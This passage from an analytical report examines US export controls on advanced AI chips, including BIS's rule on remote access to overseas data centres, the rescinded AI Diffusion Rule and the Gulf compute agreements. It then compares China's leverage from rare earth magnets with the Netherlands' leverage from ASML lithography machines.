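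A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers diversion more likely in these countries. Trade data provide some evidence of this for Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the difference consistent with smuggling, though trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons. Buyers with an American parent company do not need these licences if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

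### Does the law cover a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but it does not mention selling computing time. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate such sales, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate has not voted on it. BIS had supported the bill, so critics can reasonably question whether the 2018 law was enough.

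BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS has long required licences for goods that an exporter knows will serve a forbidden purpose, and here the purpose is renting to Chinese companies. BIS could also have included conditions on remote access in its chip export licences, though it had rarely if ever done so, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). A pending bill does not prove that an agency lacks a power, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about powers that already exist.

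The argument is much weaker for installed chips. In the Johor example, the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, and only the customer changes. Calling this a transfer comes close to regulating the service itself, which BIS had said it could not do. WilmerHale also observes that the rule does not specify which prohibition an existing operator would break by continuing without a licence after 90 days.

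A court may not settle the question soon, because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual kind of judicial review. Operators also have a practical reason to obey a rule they think is unlawful, since BIS can cut off their supply of new chips.

Who wrote the rule may matter more than its legal basis, because BIS must now decide licences and investigate violations under a rule that other departments pressed on it. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

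### How much the rule can stop

Because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, a Chinese company could legally rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Small clusters are enough for many purposes, such as running finished models, testing ideas and training small models. They could also handle larger training runs over a longer period. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips could supply in five months. But to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China now rents, Chinese companies would need to rent the maximum at about 1,600 separate data centres. Small rentals would replace only a small part of the computing power they now rent, and none of the large clusters.

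ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of the rented computing power that the rule stops, China's supply of computing power for advanced training will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop about half of the renting to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay to Chinese models would probably be shorter, because their developers also learn from published research and from distillation.

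Some Chinese companies expected the restrictions and contacted operators abroad to reserve capacity before Washington acted, according to HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. Others may rent chips inside the United States. The rule does not cover this, because a chip that an American company buys for a data centre in Virginia is never exported. Nvidia argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Its reasoning is presumably similar to its case for selling the H200, which is that Chinese developers who lose access to American chips will switch to Huawei's.

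### What the host countries stand to lose

When the Trump administration first drafted curbs on chips for Malaysia and Thailand in 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said the technology sector needed clear and consistent policies, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Companies have since built data centres in Johor largely for Chinese tenants, and they now have 90 days to get permission to keep them.

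The exemption for American buyers puts local companies at a further disadvantage. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for its first advanced chip, while Microsoft can open a data centre nearby with only monthly reports from its supplier. BIS can defend the exemption on security grounds, because it can punish an American parent company more easily, but the exemption also steers business to American clouds. The Commerce Department also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

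The Malaysian government has not openly opposed the American controls. Its trade ministry said in November that the country welcomed investment but would not let others use it to evade the controls, and the minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. Both governments have mainly presented these inquiries as enforcement of their own laws, which lets them cooperate with Washington without siding with it against China, a major trading partner of both. Cooperation may also benefit them, because BIS will consider each country's export controls and help with enforcement when deciding on licences for the five countries.

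### Visibility and leverage

The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left the gap open on purpose. Cloud access let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American suppliers and preserved leverage for later. In principle, renting is ideal for conditional access because the provider can end it at any time.

The US government knew little about these rentals. Cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government (CNAS, 2026). In August, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Public estimates of the rentals differ so widely because nobody had to report them. The government also had little practical leverage, because it had no clear power to make a Malaysian operator drop a Chinese customer.

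The new rule gives Washington that power, along with the customer records it lacked. If BIS licensed some rentals, it would know who was using the chips and could threaten to withdraw permission. The threat would worry Chinese AI companies more than it would worry Beijing. Chips in Johor never enter China, so renting them lets Chinese companies get around both Washington's and Beijing's limits on American chips. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi Jinping might not mind the rule.

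BIS has promised to decide rental licences case by case but has not named the factors it will consider. Its response to a related request is discouraging for applicants. ByteDance and Alibaba asked for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action, although it was licensing the same chip for delivery to China itself.

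## Compute offered to partner countries

Like most countries, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where ByteDance and Alibaba had hoped to install their H200 chips, are neither close American allies nor adversaries. Many of these countries want advanced chips for their own companies, and American officials have tried to use that demand to gain influence. Under President Biden, they wrote a single rule that gave most countries a fixed allowance of chips and let them qualify for more. The Trump administration dropped the rule and negotiated with governments one at a time, starting with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

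### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could buy unlimited numbers. Arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial. Exports to about 120 other countries were capped, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

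Each capped country could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the cap. A university or hospital could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A government that aligned its export controls and security rules with those of the United States could double its country's cap. A local company that met American security standards could apply to become an approved operator and buy up to 320,000 H100s over two years.

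Cloud companies from the United States and the allied countries could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, according to Mondaq, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. An American company with a million identical advanced chips would therefore have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and another 250,000 either there or in allied countries. It could send the remaining 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 to any one country, such as Brazil.

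BIS set the caps partly because it could not inspect every data centre. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they were meant to leave fewer spare chips that could end up in China. The larger allowances rewarded companies that cut their supply-chain ties with China. The location limits kept the biggest clusters under American or allied law, so that companies could not move the training of the strongest models to the Gulf for its cheap power and land.

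Partners objected to their ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the favoured allies, and Poland, a NATO member, was not. The European Commission protested. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the result a two-tiered world order that could achieve the opposite of what Washington intended. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued against the rule on grounds of US interests. Nvidia also opposed the rule, but Anthropic told the government that the rule would help the United States extend its lead.

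The caps would have hurt few countries. Fifty thousand H100s cost well over $1 billion, far more than most of the 120 countries planned to spend. The fear that buyers would turn to Chinese chips was premature, since Huawei could not meet demand in China. The diplomatic objection was stronger, because the rule treated every capped country as a suspect, including those that had done nothing to help China.

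On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised the burden on American companies, and Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export controls, noted that the department's reasons closely matched the industry's. BIS formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026. The Gulf states still needed Washington's permission in the meantime, because the licence requirement for about 40 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, predated the rule.

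BIS tried again early in 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a leaked draft that based requirements on order size. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, would have faced light checks. For orders of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI. A White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's views, and the government withdrew it in March. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, supported its aim of limiting the spread of chips but worried that a worldwide licence requirement would be used as leverage over allies.

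### The Gulf agreements

The draft's conditions resembled the terms Washington had already negotiated with the UAE. On 15 May 2025, the day the Diffusion Rule would have taken effect, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. G42's partners on the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

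Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that, in return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States. It also agreed to remove Huawei equipment and pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The White House said the UAE would help finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.

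The Diffusion Rule would not have allowed a project of this size. The partners plan to open Stargate UAE with 200 megawatts, which the research firm TrendForce estimates is enough for about 100,000 GB300 chips (Gulf Today, *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres*, 2025). At a TPP of about 60,000 each, these chips would have the computing power of roughly 380,000 H100s, more than seven times the UAE's allowance and more than G42 could have bought as an approved operator. To house all 500,000 chips of the full gigawatt, an American cloud company would have needed to own more than seven million in total.

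Saudi Arabia made its plans through Humain, an AI company its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of computing capacity over five years, which would require several hundred thousand chips, beginning with 18,000. In November 2025 Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States and raised its promised investment there to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Based on TrendForce's estimate of power use, 35,000 GB300s would use only about 70 megawatts.

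Deliveries have been slower than the announcements suggested. In May 2026, a year after the campus was unveiled, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first shipment had arrived, Ata reports in *Al Otaiba*. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026, which looks unlikely. In September Humain was already running a cloud service on Blackwell chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*, but the company has not said how many.

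| Project | Announced | Known progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI campus | 5,000 megawatts | Officials are redesigning it |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1,000 megawatts, 200 of them in 2026 | 200 megawatts nearly finished, first chips delivered, number unpublished |
| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 500 megawatts over five years | Cloud service running, about 6,000 further chips (14 megawatts) due by the end of 2026 |
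| Humain's site at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 360 megawatts in its first phase | 100 megawatts under construction, opening from late 2027 |

### Packages for other countries

The Trump administration offers the American AI Exports Program to the many governments that cannot pledge hundreds of billions of dollars. The Commerce Department launched it in October 2025 (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). It is now called the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Groups of American companies assemble complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, so a buyer such as a health ministry could order a working system from one seller.

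Applicants formed 78 groups, about three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 of them. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the groups. Selection brings government support but no contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists benefits including faster handling of export licence applications and priority access to federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to form a group for a single deal without offering a complete package.

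On the day the department announced the winners, BIS also released its new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries, which made faster licensing more valuable. The programme therefore gives the government some influence over which American companies sell there.

The programme's influence over buyers is less clear. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. This is a fair test, because the programme wins the United States nothing new if Microsoft would have sold the same system to a ministry without help. The November announcement named sellers but no buyers, so it is too early to apply the test. The programme will also need people to find buyers, and the Commerce Department's overseas trade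 service has only about 200 staff, in roughly a third of American diplomatic posts.

### What the Gulf states gave up

G42's break with China is the best evidence that supplying chips creates leverage. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the UAE. By December G42's chief executive was saying the company would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 therefore made its main concession before the 2025 agreement, while it still had no assurance of large chip supplies.

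An earlier negotiation had gone worse for the United States. The UAE wanted American F-35 fighter jets, and the United States wanted Huawei out of the UAE's mobile networks. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021. The UAE may have wanted chips more than jets, but the United States was also asking for less in the chip deal, because replacing one company's servers costs much less than rebuilding a national phone network. Huawei also could not have supplied G42 with comparable chips.

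The investment pledges are smaller concessions than they appear. The UAE announced its $1.4 trillion pledge in March 2025, two months before the campus was announced. The sum is more than twice the country's annual output, so it probably includes money that its funds would have invested in the United States anyway. The funds will also own what they buy and keep the profits, so the pledge costs the UAE only the difference between these returns and what it could have earned elsewhere.

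Some critics doubt that the United States negotiated only in the national interest. Two weeks before the campus was announced, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company said that MGX, an investment fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion deal. *The New York Times* found no evidence that either side had offered one agreement in return for the other.

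### Could Washington withdraw?

Washington can refuse to license further chips for G42 and Humain. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. American companies also hold much of the planned capacity, and Washington could order them to stop serving a customer. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 chips a year, with four-fifths going to American companies.

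A complete cut-off would harm the United States. Nvidia would lose sales, OpenAI and Oracle would lose a large site, and the UAE, which also hosts American forces, could stop investing in American data centres. A delay is a more believable threat because it would do the United States little harm and officials need not explain it. The Gulf states saw how slow licensing can be in the year between the campus's unveiling and the first delivery, whether or not anyone intended the delay as pressure.

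### What a host can demand

Host countries have bargaining power too. American developers often struggle to get enough electricity for new data centres, while the Gulf states have energy, land and capital, and can approve construction quickly. But the power needed is a heavy commitment even for the UAE, where the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

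A host's bargaining position is probably strongest before it builds. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign mining companies lost bargaining power once they had invested in a country, because they could not take the mine away. In the Gulf, state-backed companies are investing much of the money, and a data centre loses value quickly if it cannot get new chips. Humain also needs customers to justify the expense. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, and Humain hopes to use such contracts to attract outside investors (EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026)). Humain has set aside another 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). Saudi money reduces the pressure to find customers and investors, and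 in November Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million with a state infrastructure fund (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)).

War has weakened the Gulf's offer. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that officials now expect to spread the campus across the country and may put parts of it underground. G42 says the work is going as planned. Spreading it out would make it harder to destroy but lose some of the simplicity and low cost that attracted American companies.

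### Sovereign AI and China's offer

Many governments do not want to depend on American goodwill, so they seek sovereign AI, meaning control of chips, models or data centres at home. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) make the security case for it in *Sovereign by necessity*. Hospitals, power grids and cyber defences increasingly use AI, and a foreign government can switch off a model that runs abroad, as the sudden withdrawal of two American models from allies in June 2026 showed. Even allies hedge against this kind of risk, as Europe did when it built its own alternative to GPS.

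Almost no country can afford full independence in AI. A single training run for a leading model will soon cost more than $1 billion, and a 1-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Catching up with older models is much cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. After two years, matching a model takes about an eighth of the original computing power, so a country can afford to match older leading models but not current ones. Running an open-weight model for government use in a domestic data centre costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

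National AI projects have mostly changed what countries depend on without ending their dependence on foreign suppliers. A CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found that about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but will import the chips and pay about twice the American price for electricity. Domestic data centres are still useful, because a government whose chips keep working after foreign supplies are cut off has time to find another supplier and is harder to coerce.

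Chinese academics raise a different objection to American supply. The Fudan paper warns that inspections by American officials, like those envisaged in the withdrawn draft, would turn data centres in other countries into something like an American "enclave". But it is hard to see how Washington could detect smuggling or forbidden renting without some inspections, and the paper does not suggest another way.

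China's alternative is weak in hardware. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the government retracted the statement almost at once. Huawei has offered Gulf and Asian buyers only small quantities of chips.

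Chinese models are a much stronger offer. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, adapt them to a local language and run them without the developer's permission, although China could withhold later versions. These models compete with American ones, but they run well on Nvidia's chips, which makes those chips more useful. American leverage over partner countries therefore comes mostly from hardware. The export programme sells chips and models together, which may persuade some buyers to use American models too, but a buyer that owns its chips can run any model. In September 2025, four months after the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen.

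## Chinese rare earths and Dutch lithography machines

Washington can ration chips to the Gulf because American companies design them, but the factories that make those chips rely on suppliers in countries with their own export rules. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for car motors, missiles and the moving parts of chip-making machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the most advanced of those machines. In 2025 China used its dominance in rare earths to make the United States suspend a major export rule. The Netherlands has negotiated with Washington for years over sales to China and has gained little beyond delays.

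### Why the magnets are hard to replace

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together and react almost identically, so separating them is difficult. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and stir in a solvent that takes up some of the metals slightly more readily than others. They repeat this step hundreds of times to get a pure product, and the process leaves toxic and sometimes radioactive waste. Most Western producers left the business to China in the 1990s and 2000s.

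In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 percent, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. China also made 94 percent of sintered magnets, a strong type pressed and baked from powder, up from about half in 2005.

Magnets that have to work at high temperatures, such as those in electric cars, also need a little dysprosium or terbium. Manufacturers use less of these scarce metals if they spread them along the boundaries between the magnet's tiny grains. The IEA says that gaps in equipment and know-how, including for this technique, make new plants outside China slower and more expensive to build. According to Industrial Info (2026), the IEA estimates that meeting demand without China would take around $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it for refining.

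Rare earths are a trivial expense for most buyers. They make up less than 1 percent of a vehicle's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), so carmakers had little reason to pay for a second supplier, even though they cannot finish a car without the motors that contain them.

### From licences to a truce

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost all of America's trading partners, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 18 of 2025* (2025) required licences to export to any country seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them. Officials approved licences slowly, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run out of magnets.

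Washington responded that month by stopping American companies from selling chip-design software to China. In early July, after talks in London, it lifted that ban while China sped up its licences. Two weeks later Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, and Howard Lutnick told reporters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

The truce broke down in September, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. Until then, a Chinese company on the Entity List could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so 30 percent held by one and 20 percent by another are enough to trigger the restrictions, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. Exporters had to find out who owned a customer as well as check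 whether it was on the list.

China's reply on 9 October went much further than its April licences. In *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), it claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1 percent or more of their value. A German company selling a $5,000 motor unit to a toolmaker in Japan would need Beijing's permission if the unit's magnets contained $5 of Chinese dysprosium. Officials would normally refuse sales to foreign armed forces, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. They would decide case by case on goods used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses.

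The notice closely resembled American rules in its reach over foreign products and its treatment of subsidiaries. Beijing had probably prepared most of it in advance, since it was detailed and came only nine days after BIS published the affiliates rule.

Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and paused port fees on Chinese ships. China also promised to buy American soybeans and end its investigations of American chip companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

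### What China won, and for how long

The affiliates rule was the only export control that Washington eased in the November truce, which left the limits on AI chips and chip-making equipment unchanged. Counting the software ban and the H20 decision, China had obtained the reversal of three American measures in 2025, each less than four months old when Washington gave way. It had not got Washington to ease any of the main controls in force since 2022. Washington later did so by licensing the H200, but Trump had commercial reasons for that too.

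The rule matters to China even while it is suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the suspension to save exporters only 245 licence applications in a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). The larger effect would have come from companies that, instead of applying for licences, stopped selling to any Chinese customer whose ownership they could not establish.

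The White House exaggerated when it said China's general licences, which cover repeated shipments to American users, amounted to "the de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. Beijing kept the April licensing system, as Semafor reported in *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025). The IEA found in 2026 that dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, a gap that traders would have closed if they could export freely.

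In November 2026 the two governments extended the truce by only about two months.

| Measure | Date introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on sales of these minerals to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
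| American affiliates rule | September 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on foreign-made goods with rare earths | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

American officials think China has delivered fewer minerals than it promised, a former official told The National (*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). China objects to the rule on renting chips abroad, which BIS released days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But China's account of the summit did not mention chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) observes, and on 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban.

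China's control of rare earths had stopped one American rule but did not deter the next. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best protection against officials who want more controls. Reimposing the rare earth rules would end the truce and that protection. A day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing may therefore soon have less to lose by reimposing the rules.

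### ASML's machines and their American parts

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. To produce EUV light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, striking each one twice and heating it to about 220,000 degrees. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

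ASML builds about 70 EUV machines a year. Canon, in Japan, sells a machine that stamps patterns onto wafers instead, but it has not solved the problem of stamp wear. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Even with complete drawings, a rival would lack the experience of ASML's engineers, who work on the machines in customers' factories.

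The machines also contain American technology. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and ASML licenses EUV patents from the US Department of Energy because the early research took place in American government laboratories. US export rules ordinarily apply to a foreign product only if American parts make up a certain share of its value, often 25 percent. In October 2023 BIS cut that share to zero for some DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single American component was enough for the rules to apply.

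### What Dutch and American officials remember

The Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. In 2022 Washington asked the Dutch to restrict exports of the better DUV machines too. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said the United States could not simply impose these restrictions, "because the Americans need us too."

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested that claim by interviewing former senior officials from both governments and found some signs of Dutch influence. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before its allies had agreed to do the same, which a senior American official called a "down payment". The Dutch rules did not come until June 2023, and ASML could ship under licence for months after that. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

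These concessions look smaller on closer study. American officials would not have restricted their own companies unless they expected it to slow China, and the two governments had agreed on the timetable in their January 2023 deal. When Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

The foreign direct product rule could have forced ASML to comply from the start, and one American called it a "pistol on the table". The former officials said they had held back from using it mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies, and partly because allies might redesign their products without American parts. None of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

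People who know that the Dutch did not retaliate may underestimate how much the possibility worried them at the time. The study also can't show what a threat to withhold machines would have achieved, because the Dutch government never made one. It shows only that owning a chokepoint won few concessions without a threat. The interviewees' explanation for why the government made no threat is convincing. Stopping EUV deliveries would have ruined the Netherlands' most valuable company, and Washington could have responded by withholding parts for the machines.

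### The MATCH Act and the machines already in China

Dutch restraint was safest while the White House valued voluntary cooperation. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making equipment. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the government could extend this by up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign companies. They would cover all immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to produce finer lines. China has at least 340 DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

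Chinese companies have stockpiled enough Dutch lithography machines for about three years of growth, so a ban on new sales would take effect slowly. A ban on servicing would affect them sooner, because without ASML's engineers, Chinese factories would produce fewer good chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief estimated that a full ban would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. That estimate must include lost machine sales, because IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the service revenue at risk at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

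Opponents argue that Chinese engineers would take over the abandoned machines and learn from dismantling them. The risk is real, but they could already take some of the machines apart, and running hundreds of them without spare parts or software updates is harder than copying one. John Moolenaar argues that Beijing will use the machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market, whatever Washington does. In the meantime, ASML still has to comply with Chinese law, including decrees adopted in 2026 that penalise foreign companies for breaking contracts to obey other countries' sanctions.

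The Dutch have lobbied hard against the bill. Their trade minister went to Washington in June, and in November their foreign minister said in Beijing that the aim was to stop it from passing. The White House told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. The EU's trade commissioner said allies should agree on export controls together, and reportedly asked ministers to discuss the subject quietly to avoid annoying Washington.

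On 3 December the last senator whose approval the bill needed agreed to add it to the annual defence law, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators made one change that helps the Dutch company ASML. Earlier versions would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines, but the new version would let them do so with American permission, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

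### What turns a chokepoint into leverage

ASML's technology is harder to copy than a magnet, yet China gained more from its control of magnets than the Netherlands did from lithography machines. One reason is that China had less to lose by withholding supply. It earns little from rare earths compared with the output that depends on them, which the IEA puts at $6.5 trillion, so it could hold up shipments for months at a small loss. The Netherlands would have had to stop its largest exporter from supplying its best customers.

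China was also less exposed to retaliation. It needs American chips and buyers, but it had spent years reducing that dependence and could respond to American tariffs with its own. The Netherlands relies on the United States for ASML's parts and for much of its defence. Washington could have retaliated against a Dutch embargo in several ways at once, and the Dutch could not have countered any of them effectively.

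A magnet shortage also does harm quickly. Ford's line stopped within two months of the April licensing requirement, and the company's losses became a political problem before anyone could build a substitute. By contrast, a chip factory that cannot buy another EUV machine keeps running the ones it has. Ending maintenance of machines in Taiwan or Arizona would do damage faster, but it would harm the Netherlands' own allies.

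Government control over companies explains less of the difference. Beijing has merged most of its rare earth industry into two state-owned groups and can set their output, whereas ASML is a private company with its own interests. According to Dylan, the scale of ASML's sales to China in 2023 surprised the Dutch government. But it could legally refuse licences, and did so when Washington insisted.

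Because all these conditions favoured China, comparing the two suppliers cannot show which mattered most. A dispute between the two countries gives a better idea. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, is on the Entity List. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips. These are simple components that several rivals also make, but carmakers need months to test and approve replacements, and some cut production within weeks. China began allowing exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, although a Dutch court had separately removed the Chinese chief executive. Nexperia's chips are far easier to replace than an EUV machine, so how quickly a cutoff does harm probably matters more than how advanced the product is.

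### How quickly buyers can escape

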